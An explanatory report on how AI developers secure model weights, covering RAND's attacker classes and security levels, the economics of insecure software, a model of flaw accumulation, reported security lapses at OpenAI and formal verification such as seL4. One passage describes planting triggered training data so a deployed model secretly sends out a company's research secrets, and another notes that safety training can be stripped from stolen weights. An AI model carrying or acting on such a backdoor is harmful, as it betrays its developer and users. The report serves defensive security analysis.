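# How AI developers secure their own software: fast development, high assurance and the protection of model weights

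## What has to be protected, and from whom?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, protect their work largely with the same tools as other software companies, such as passwords, access lists, encryption, data centre guards and a team that watches the logs. They are unusual in that the product of years of research and very large computing bills is a single file, the model's weights, and many people and programs need some kind of access to it for the company to function. These companies also compete on how fast they turn ideas into working models, and many protective measures slow that work. Protecting the weights was once a purely commercial matter, but governments now take an interest too, because foreign intelligence services might want a copy.

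### The file and its value

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. After many repetitions, the weights encode whatever the model can do. Running the model also requires its architecture, which describes how the weights fit together and what arithmetic to do with them.

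The size of the file is the number of weights times the space each one takes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, about the capacity of a well-equipped laptop. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, put frontier models in this range in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the study that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, and expected them to grow. Its figure rests on an outside estimate for GPT-4 from 2023, so it is a rough guide to today's models. The size helps defenders because two terabytes take about four and a half hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second line, which gives a company that monitors its egress (the data leaving its network) some chance of noticing.

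A thief who takes customer records has to find a use for them, and the victim can cancel the cards and reset the passwords. A developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its model, and according to RAND the thief needs only two more things to use it. These are the architecture, which a skilled thief might work out from the structure of the weights, and hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training a model is far more expensive. The reported costs for two 2023 models were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for frontier models in general. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which work at once, with stolen research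 know-how, which is also a target but is useful only to a thief who has the computers and engineers to act on it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also run it without the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests and the staff who ban abusive accounts, are outside the model and aren't copied with it. The copy does keep its training to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove this with further training. Anyone can legally do the same with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

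Open-weight models also limit the value of stolen weights. If a freely available model can do nearly everything that a secret one can, the thief gains little. Moonshot, a Chinese company, concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall, but claims that it beats some of them at particular tasks. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable just after a developer has trained something new, when the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is largest.

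### One model's way through the stack

Engineers call the layers of machines and software beneath a product its stack. A new model begins there in the code repository, the shared store of source code for training and running models. The repository contains the programs that will later read and write the weights, though not the weights themselves. An engineer who slips a few lines into those programs, or an intruder using that engineer's account, can arrange access to the weights in advance. The repository also contains the model's architecture. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights because many people need it for their daily work and it is small enough to memorize.

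The code then goes from the repository to the build and deployment pipeline, a set of programs that fetch outside software libraries, assemble everything into runnable software, and install it on the company's machines with little human involvement. The pipeline has its own credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system), which tend to be powerful because it must install software on machines that hold weights. Anyone who controls the pipeline, or one of the libraries it fetches, may be able to reach the weights without an account on those machines.

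The weights are created on the training cluster, which consists of thousands of processors connected to run one long computation. During training, the model is split across the processors' memory. The training program can read and overwrite every weight, and usually so can the researchers who launched it and the administrators who maintain the cluster.

A crash could waste weeks of this work, so the program saves the complete weights to disk at intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints, and a long run leaves many of them on disk. Storage administrators can open them, and so can backup programs and any other job with permission to read the directory. A thief who copies a late checkpoint from a poorly protected disk gets something about as valuable as the finished model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists stray copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route and reports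 expert estimates that state attackers would have more than an 80% chance of exploiting them at an ordinary technology company.

Researchers then take the trained model onto their own machines, where they train it further on special material, test it for dangerous abilities and let it write and run code. Ideally, they do this inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which neither the code nor the model can reach other systems. Many people at this stage have good reasons to want the weights. Studying how a model works inside, or adjusting it, often requires direct access to them, so a rule that nobody may read the raw file hinders this work, though it would bother hardly anyone elsewhere.

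Serving machines load the finished model's weights into memory and answer requests from customers and the company's own staff. Customers only send and receive text, with no direct access to the weights. But the serving program, which constantly reads the weights, also handles any input the public sends. Engineers on call may have access to these machines, and so may the staff of a cloud company that owns the hardware. A developer may also install the model at another organisation, which then runs it and stores the weights on its own premises.

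Staff laptops should hold no weights, and RAND expects even moderately secure companies to keep weights only on servers. But laptops do hold credentials for the company's other systems. The break-in at LastPass, the password manager company, started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get in or get something out. Most of a frontier model's attack surface lies outside the file that holds its weights, and part of it consists of people. An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider. RAND's interviewees disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

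### Theft and alteration

An attacker who reaches the weights can copy them, which security engineers call a loss of confidentiality. The attacker can also secretly change the weights, or the code and data that produce them, which is a loss of integrity.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be retrieved. In March 2023 the press reported that a Meta language model had appeared online, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak there.

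Operation Aurora, an older case involving ordinary software, illustrates the threat to integrity. It was a campaign of targeted phishing (messages that trick the recipient into letting the attacker in) that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. Wired reported in 2010 that the intruders had been able to alter source code, which does not mean that they did. At an AI developer, the same access would let an attacker influence what a model learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an attacker could use such tampering for theft, by planting material in the training data that makes the deployed model, when triggered, collect the company's research secrets and send them out.

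The size of the weights file makes theft harder, because a thief has to move terabytes of data, but it hardly protects against tampering. An attacker who wants to alter a model may need only a few changed lines of code or a batch of doctored documents, and the developer goes on running the result and trusting it. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights. Some of the measures it recommends, such as regularly comparing machines with a known good configuration, would also help to catch tampering, but its rating scale measures how hard a model is to steal.

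### RAND's attackers and security levels

The study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are mundane, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or talking an employee out of a password by phone. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribery, reading the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, or getting an agent hired. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few for which several experts said secret cases existed.

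RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system would need to stop attackers of that class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
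|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs; training in basic security for new staff |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals: one capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or a member of staff with access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
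| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; processors that keep weights encrypted during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; mathematical verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

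The classes describe operations, and one country can mount operations of several classes. By RAND's definition, a leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. To decide which level of security it needs, a developer therefore has to guess how badly a state wants its model. The dollar figures also understate states' resources, since they cover only the individual operation and exclude infrastructure built over decades, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

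OC3 groups a disgruntled researcher with no hacking skill with an experienced criminal gang because, according to RAND, defending against either costs about the same. The measures needed overlap only partly, so SL3 includes both sets. SL2 does not account for insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The odds that experts gave each class of attacker show more clearly how the classes differ. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. According to RAND, an amateur has at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting one to advance a theft, a crime syndicate 60 to 80 percent, and a state more than 80 percent. The syndicate's odds of having a ready stock of zero-days are lower, at 20 to 40 percent, while those of a state's top-priority operation stay above 80 percent. For getting an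 agent hired, the odds are at most 20 percent for every class below the states, roughly even for an ordinary state operation, and again above 80 percent for a top-priority one. RAND says that only states can use eight of the attack vectors, though the scores in its table give nine. A company that has worried only about criminals has had little reason to prepare for these.

As a rule of thumb, RAND placed each measure against a given attack vector in the lowest level whose attacker has a better than 20 percent chance of making that vector work. It then adjusted the lists of measures over several rounds of consultation, partly to add redundancy in case any single defence failed.

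Later research and press coverage have adopted the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes its aim as a step from SL3 to SL4 that would lengthen the time needed to copy weights covertly from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks the middle level into 262 specific controls, which RAND thinks a company could put in place within six to twelve months, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers the top level. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify the report.

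### Where the levels come from

All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: security officials from government, security specialists from industry, current and former staff of AI companies, and two experts on insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion. They are not arithmetic averages, because some interviewees gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. When an expert called an attack infeasible but the record showed that someone had carried it out, RAND relied on the record. RAND did not build a system to one of the levels and pay people to break into it.

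The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued over details. They disagreed in principle about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The levels are thus least certain for the attackers who worry governments most. RAND's wording reflects this uncertainty, since an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be reached.

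There is some reason to think that the scores tend to underestimate the attacker. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the published cases are a small sample that understates what attackers can do. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the vectors, including social engineering and all those specific to AI, as likely to change very quickly.

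The odds are also easy to misread. They assume a victim with SL1 protection, and they give the chance that an attack contributes to a theft, which is greater than the chance that the thief gets the weights. There are no corresponding figures for a company at SL3 or SL4, and the definitions use "likely" without giving it a number. Each score also covers only a single attempt by a single attacker. If ten groups independently try the same attack and each has a 20 percent chance, the most that RAND's lowest score allows, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent.

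## Why does software built for speed tend to be less secure?

The attackers RAND describes would exploit flaws and loose permissions, most of which get into a company's systems during ordinary work, as competent people write and change software under pressure to finish. Engineers use "velocity" to mean how fast an organisation turns ideas into running code and finished experiments. High velocity can weaken security in several ways. The first begins with what customers will pay for, before anyone writes code.

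### Who pays for security

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave the classic account in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does, citing cash machine fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless and fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

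Anderson used the same kind of reasoning to explain why software companies ship products with known weaknesses. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, a popular system becomes more useful with each new user, and switching to a rival is expensive. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so being early matters a great deal. A company that spends another year looking for flaws may find that its customers have already committed to a competitor. Anderson summed up this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational.

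A company in this position also has to please the engineers who write programs for its system, and security makes their work harder. Microsoft's Windows NT had access controls, but Anderson noted that most applications ran with administrator privilege, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Stricter controls would have made the system less attractive to those engineers, whose programs gave customers a reason to buy it.

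Customers could avoid insecure software if they could recognize it. Anderson applied to software an argument that the economist George Akerlof made about used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so only lemons are on offer, and once buyers notice this the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, software buyers can easily compare features and prices but have no good way to compare resistance to attack, so a seller who spends more on security can't charge more for it.

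Independent testing ought to help, but Anderson pointed out that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the seller pays the evaluator and so has a reason to look for a lenient one. His evidence was about half a dozen disputed cases in which he had been involved. He had no price data to show that software is a market for lemons, in which bad products drive out good ones. He relied on the logic of the argument and on frequent complaints from security specialists that this was happening.

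Some of this applies to AI developers. Paying chatbot customers cannot tell how well the company guards its model's weights, and they would lose little themselves if a foreign agency copied the weights. The company would lose some of its lead, so it has more reason to care than the British banks had, but other people would bear much of the harm that a thief could do with the model. The argument from switching costs fits less well, because many customers can move between companies' models fairly easily. That may well intensify the race, since a developer has to win its customers again with each release.

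### Shortcuts that outlast the rush

A company of ten people can often sensibly give everyone access to everything. If they share one password for the storage system, they save time, and the risk is small because they all know each other. By the time the company has two thousand employees, that password may be in hundreds of scripts and configuration files that nobody has listed. Leaving it alone causes no visible trouble, but an engineer who changes it will break some of those programs that same day and have to answer for it.

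Broad permissions persist for the same reason. Granting access to a directory takes a minute, but before withdrawing it, someone has to find out who relies on it. Fast growth makes this worse, because a rule such as "all staff can read this" that was written for a small group ends up covering everyone the company hires.

An attacker who steals one employee's credentials can use all of that employee's access without exploiting any flaw in the software. A company that keeps its programs up to date and tests them well can therefore still lose a great deal through one stolen password if it gives employees the same broad access they had when there were only ten of them.

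### How flaws accumulate

Software companies usually have a second engineer read each change before it goes live, and automated tests catch some of what the reader misses. Some flaws get through anyway and stay in the system until someone finds them. A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how their number depends on the pace of change. Suppose that r new flaws enter the system each week and that the company finds and fixes a fraction k of the existing stock, S, each week. Then

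S next week = S + r − kS

and the stock stops changing when the number fixed, kS, equals the number that enter, r. It settles at r/k.

If a company makes 1,000 changes a week and 1 percent of them contain a flaw, r is 10. If it also finds 5 percent of the stock each week, it has about 200 flaws at any time, and each one stays open for 20 weeks on average. The table shows what happens when the company doubles its pace.

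| Changes a week | Share of flaws found each week | Flaws present | Average time a flaw stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 200 | 20 weeks |
| 2,000 | 5% | 400 | 20 weeks |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 800 | 40 weeks |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 10 weeks |

If the detection rate stays the same, the stock of flaws doubles. But the same reviewers now have twice as many changes to read, and if this halves the share of flaws they find, the stock quadruples. To stay at 200 flaws, the company has to double its original detection rate. The table leaves out a worse case, in which the security team can deal with at most ten flaws a week. At the faster pace, the stock then grows by ten a week without limit.

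The number of flaws also falls slowly. If the company in the first row stopped all changes except repairs, it would still have about 180 of its 200 flaws after two weeks. A short pause gives people time to fix problems they already know about, but it does little about flaws nobody has found.

The more of these flaws there are, the more likely an attacker is to find one he can use. If he has a 1 percent chance of finding and using any given flaw, the chance that at least one works is about 18 percent with 20 flaws and 87 percent with 200. A single flaw rarely gets him to something as valuable as a model's weights, so he usually needs a chain of them, perhaps one to get onto a machine, another to become its administrator and a third to reach the storage where the weights are. The defender can stop him by breaking the chain at any point, which is why RAND's higher security levels require several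 independent layers. But each additional flaw gives the attacker more chains to try.

Anderson used a numerical example to show the attacker's advantage over the defender. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can test the program for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. According to Anderson, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in a year but has only a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson seems to have miscalculated, since his assumptions imply one bug per thousand hours of testing. Brian would then find 10,000 bugs and have a 1 percent chance, which strengthens Anderson's point.

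Anderson considered three ways Brian might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy would then need just a hundred helpers, still far less effort than the defence requires. Second, a single fix may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) prevents a common kind of memory error. Memory-safe programming languages now do this more thoroughly. In the model above, such a fix lowers r permanently without slowing anybody down. Third, engineers can make the trusted computing base, the parts that must all work correctly for security to hold, so small that they can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make life harder for application developers.

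### The evidence that fast teams fail less

The main evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and quality comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys people who work in software about how their teams deliver changes. It has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. According to DORA's own history of its metrics, it had found by 2015 that the teams that released changes fastest also had the fewest failures.

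DORA now uses five measures, which Nathen Harvey divides into two groups in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Throughput covers how long a finished change takes to go live, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. According to Harvey, good teams do well on both because they make small changes, which are easier to understand and undo.

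DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and sorts teams into seven groups. Two groups, with about 40 percent of respondents, were both fast and stable. Another group, with 15 percent, was stable but slower than most. But a group with 10 percent was both slow and unstable, as was a smaller group whose products were otherwise good. A company should not expect fewer failures just because it releases less often.

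Speed also directly helps security, because a team that can release quickly can also fix flaws quickly. About 24 percent of DORA's respondents said a finished change took less than a day to go live, while 15 percent said it took more than a month. In the illustrative model, where the company finds ten flaws a week, a four-week delay between writing a fix and installing it would leave about 40 known flaws open at any time. A one-day delay would leave one or two. Known flaws, like the one that attackers used to begin the LastPass break-in, are often the most dangerous because attackers may have read about them too.

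All this concerns accidents, though, and it is doubtful how far it applies to attacks. DORA measures failures by the percentage of changes that "result in degraded service" and then need repair. If a change accidentally lets every employee read a directory of model checkpoints, the service runs as before and the team counts the change as a success. If someone copies the checkpoints a year later, the measures may still not change. One of DORA's broader scores, for product quality, does cover keeping information safe, but it combines this with things like speed and usefulness. It also relies on the judgement of respondents, who can't report a break-in that nobody has noticed.

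Anderson's bugs show why a flaw that rarely causes accidents can still be useful to an attacker. Someone using the software continuously would encounter a bug that appears once in a billion hours about once in 114,000 years, so by any ordinary standard of reliability it isn't worth fixing. But an attacker who has found it can trigger it at will. Ordinary use also reveals the bugs that users tend to run into, while an attacker can look for the ones they don't.

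Another limit of the survey is that speed and stability may go together only because well-run companies are good at both. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) also notes that managers often use the figures to benchmark their teams, which the researchers have always insisted is a misuse. In the 2025 survey, people who used AI more at work reported higher throughput but also more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributed the instability to a greater volume of change without the strong automated tests, good version control (records that let engineers inspect and undo changes) and fast feedback needed to control it.

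DORA's findings are therefore a good reason not to slow everything down, but they are weak evidence that fast teams are secure. The capabilities that support fast releases, such as automated tests and the ability to undo a change, are as useful for security as for reliability. The damage comes from habitually approving changes and permissions without asking what an attacker could do with them. A company can install an urgent fix within an hour and still make a researcher wait two days for access to the raw weights.

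### The warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters described how these pressures had worked at OpenAI, in a report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that employees had raised security concerns with top executives and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

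The sources said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo". This lets engineers find and reuse each other's work and change several connected programs at once, but it also meant that anybody with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their job. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into the repository in July 2026.

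Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, they said, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. The New York Times had reported a related complaint in late September, in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Two employees had written to executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to messages that the Times saw, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

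Another reason is openness. Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers discuss unfinished work freely, and Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to preserve some of this openness because it attracts good people and helps them have ideas. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

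An intruder had already exploited this in early 2023, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. He took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems on which the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the police, because it believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It later told Reuters that he had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is reassuring about OpenAI's access controls, but it also means that every employee could read technical details worth stealing.

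Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. This is one former employee's reading of other people's motives, but it agrees with what Anderson's economics would predict and with what the other staff told Reuters about their meetings with management.

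OpenAI disputes much of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, who became its head of information security in October 2024. A spokeswoman described OpenAI as one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in defence. One of Reuters's sources said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure. A spokesman had told the Times that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

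The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the sources were mostly describing how OpenAI used to work and the company was mostly describing how it works now. Neither gave enough dates to show when things changed, and outsiders have only the sources' anonymous recollections and the company's word to go on. Even without the weights in it, the monorepo could help an attacker reach them, depending on which programs it contains.

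On 3 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI published a post announcing another internal "security sprint" and higher rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reproduced the post in *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. In September, according to the Times, it paid $500 for a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device.

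## What does high assurance mean, and what does it cost?

High assurance means having strong evidence that a system meets its security requirements even against a skilled attacker. Paying outsiders to report flaws, as OpenAI does, finds some flaws but doesn't show how many remain. The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof. Researchers developed most of the method for American military computers between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. A small piece of software checks every access, its designers state exactly what it must guarantee, and someone then shows that it meets those guarantees.

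### A small program that checks everything

The problem arose with the time-sharing systems of the 1960s. Earlier computers ran one program after another, but these systems held many users' programs in the same memory, so a flaw in the operating system could let one user read another's data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency set out the military's requirements in 1967. He said designers had to assume that users' programs were hostile and confine unrestricted access to memory to a few well-tested pieces of code. He thought this would add at most about 10 percent to the cost of the software.

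Five years later, a US Air Force panel under the consultant James P. Anderson reported that testers who tried to get around the controls of existing systems had always succeeded. The panel thought patching the holes was probably futile and adopted two ideas from Major Roger Schell, the reference monitor and the security kernel. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. A security kernel is the software that does this checking. It sits beneath the rest of the operating system, so a mistake in, say, the printing software doesn't let an attacker bypass the check. The kernel, the hardware it runs on and any other software that can break its rules make up the trusted computing base.

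The kernel also needs rules to enforce, and for years most designers took them from the Bell–LaPadula model of the early 1970s. Under the first rule, a user with a "secret" clearance can read secret and unclassified files but not top-secret ones. The second rule prevents a program that can read secret files from writing to less secret ones. Otherwise, a malicious program run by someone with the right clearance could copy secret material into a file that anyone can open.

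Programs can also communicate through covert channels, without reading or writing each other's files. For example, one program might keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and another might interpret the time at which it gets to run as a message. Designers in the 1970s found that they could not close every covert channel without badly slowing the system for legitimate users, so they slowed the channels instead. This helps a great deal in protecting a model's weights. At 1,000 bits per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit key that decrypts them would take about a quarter of a second.

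### From testing to proof

Most software companies rely on testing. A test can reveal a flaw, but an operating system has far too many possible states to test them all. An independent evaluator gives a second opinion and can study the system's design as well as its behaviour. A formal proof covers every case if its assumptions hold.

The US Department of Defense arranged these kinds of evidence into classes in its 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book.

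| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection |
| C | Users control who can read their files, and the system records what happens |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | The designers write a formal model of the security rules |
| B3 | The trusted computing base leaves out code that security does not need, and the designers argue convincingly that its specification fits the model |
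| A1 | The features are the same as in B3, but the designers use formal methods to show that the specification fits the model |

According to the National Academies' summary of the classes, A1 systems differ from B3 systems only in the analysis behind them. That analysis covers only the design. A 1979 plan had also included proofs of the code, but specialists in one early project proved only two to six lines per working day, and the whole field probably had fewer than 200 such specialists. The department expected to add a class A2 for these proofs but never did.

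Experts disagreed about whether a proof of the design alone was worth having. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called such a proof a "travesty of mathematical proof" because nobody had shown that the running program followed the verified design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied to this kind of criticism that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its maker would be three or four versions ahead. He thought that looking for mistakes in the design would bring the earliest benefit, since a proof about the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong.

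The Orange Book also tied features to evidence, so a simple device with very strong evidence had no suitable class. European governments separated the two, and the international Common Criteria largely followed them. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which mainly requires testing, to EAL7, which requires formal verification of the design. Ross Anderson was criticising this scheme when he complained that sellers pay their own evaluators. Heiser (2021) adds in his lecture slides, *Verification and seL4*, that authorities rarely revoke an evaluator's licence, which could encourage evaluators to compete by lowering their standards.

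A rating also applies only to the configuration that the evaluators examined. In 1996 Windows NT had a rating in the Orange Book's class C, but according to MacKenzie and Pottinger the rating covered only stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled. Similarly, a certificate for one component is weak evidence that an AI developer's cluster of thousands of connected machines is secure.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

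An Australian team went beyond A1 in 2009 by proving the code of a working kernel. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a microkernel, a kernel that provides only basic services, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. Windows and Linux have many millions of lines.

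The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The team then proved that each level "refines" the one above it. For the C program, this means that if it and the specification start in matching states, then whenever the program takes a step, the specification allows a step that leads to a matching state again. Because this holds at every step, the C program never does anything that the specification forbids. The proof assumes that users' programs can do anything, so it covers malicious ones. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

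The kernel therefore cannot crash, enter an endless loop or fail because of a malformed request, as long as the assumptions hold. Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must always be true, such as that a reference to an object never points to garbage.

The work also produced unusually good figures on what testing misses. Before the proof of the C code started in earnest, students had used the kernel and engineers had begun to adapt it to another processor, and these activities had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. Klein and colleagues report that many of the defects they found could crash the kernel or make it vulnerable. Neumann was right that the design was a good place to look for bugs, since the earlier proof about the design had led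 to some 500 changes to the specifications, about half of them connected with bugs. But the 144 defects were in code that engineers had written from a verified design, and a proof in the style of A1 would have missed them.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code, the cache management and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. A later automated check, described on the blog microkerneldude, extends the proof to the compiled program, so the compiler no longer has to be correct. The specification can still be wrong, in which case the proof would show only that the kernel contains the same mistake. It helps that the specification is about a third as long as the code and easier to reason about. The 2009 proof also covered only a single processor. It did not cover how long the kernel's operations take, so it did not rule out covert channels based on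 timing.

### What the proof cost

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and methods and 11 into work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, later put the total at about 25 person-years, for 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Counting only the 11 person-years, the rate was about three verified lines per working day. That is no faster than in the early 1980s, but the result is much stronger than most of the earlier projects achieved.

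For a company that constantly changes its software, the effort of redoing a proof may matter more than the effort of producing the first one. Klein and colleagues gave several examples of the effort needed to redo proofs, but did not measure it systematically.

| Change to the kernel | Work to build it | Work to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Not given | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
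| A new request that combines existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A faster way to reply to messages, under 5% of the code | Not given | About one person-year |

The last example shows why nobody can predict the work of updating a proof from the size of a change. The new feature was small, but it broke assumptions the team had relied on throughout the proof. An AI developer that made 1,000 changes a week would need about 500 people just to keep its proofs up to date, even if each change took only half a person-week. But a proved kernel needs no repairs for implementation bugs as long as the proof's assumptions hold, and such repairs take up much of the work on ordinary software.

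The team expected a similar kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof now that the tools existed. A million lines of code would take about 800 person-years at that rate, and about 1,500 at the rate achieved for seL4. Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that the work grows in proportion to the code. Every operation has to preserve every invariant it could affect. If a system has ten times as many operations and ten times as many invariants, there are up to a hundred times as many combinations to check, unless its designers keep the parts well separated.

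A million lines is also a low figure. In a proposal for a national effort on AI security, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the code of leading AI companies at up to billions of lines. IFP calls for government research into verification methods that people without special training could use. Nobody is going to prove a developer's whole stack correct at the rates achieved by hand, though AI that writes proofs may also bring the cost down.

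Ordinary certification can be expensive too. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and provided less assurance than the proof did. This is a rough figure from people with an interest in making proofs look cheap, but it suggests that a proof can be worth the money for a few thousand lines of code that rarely change.

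### Digital's VAX security kernel

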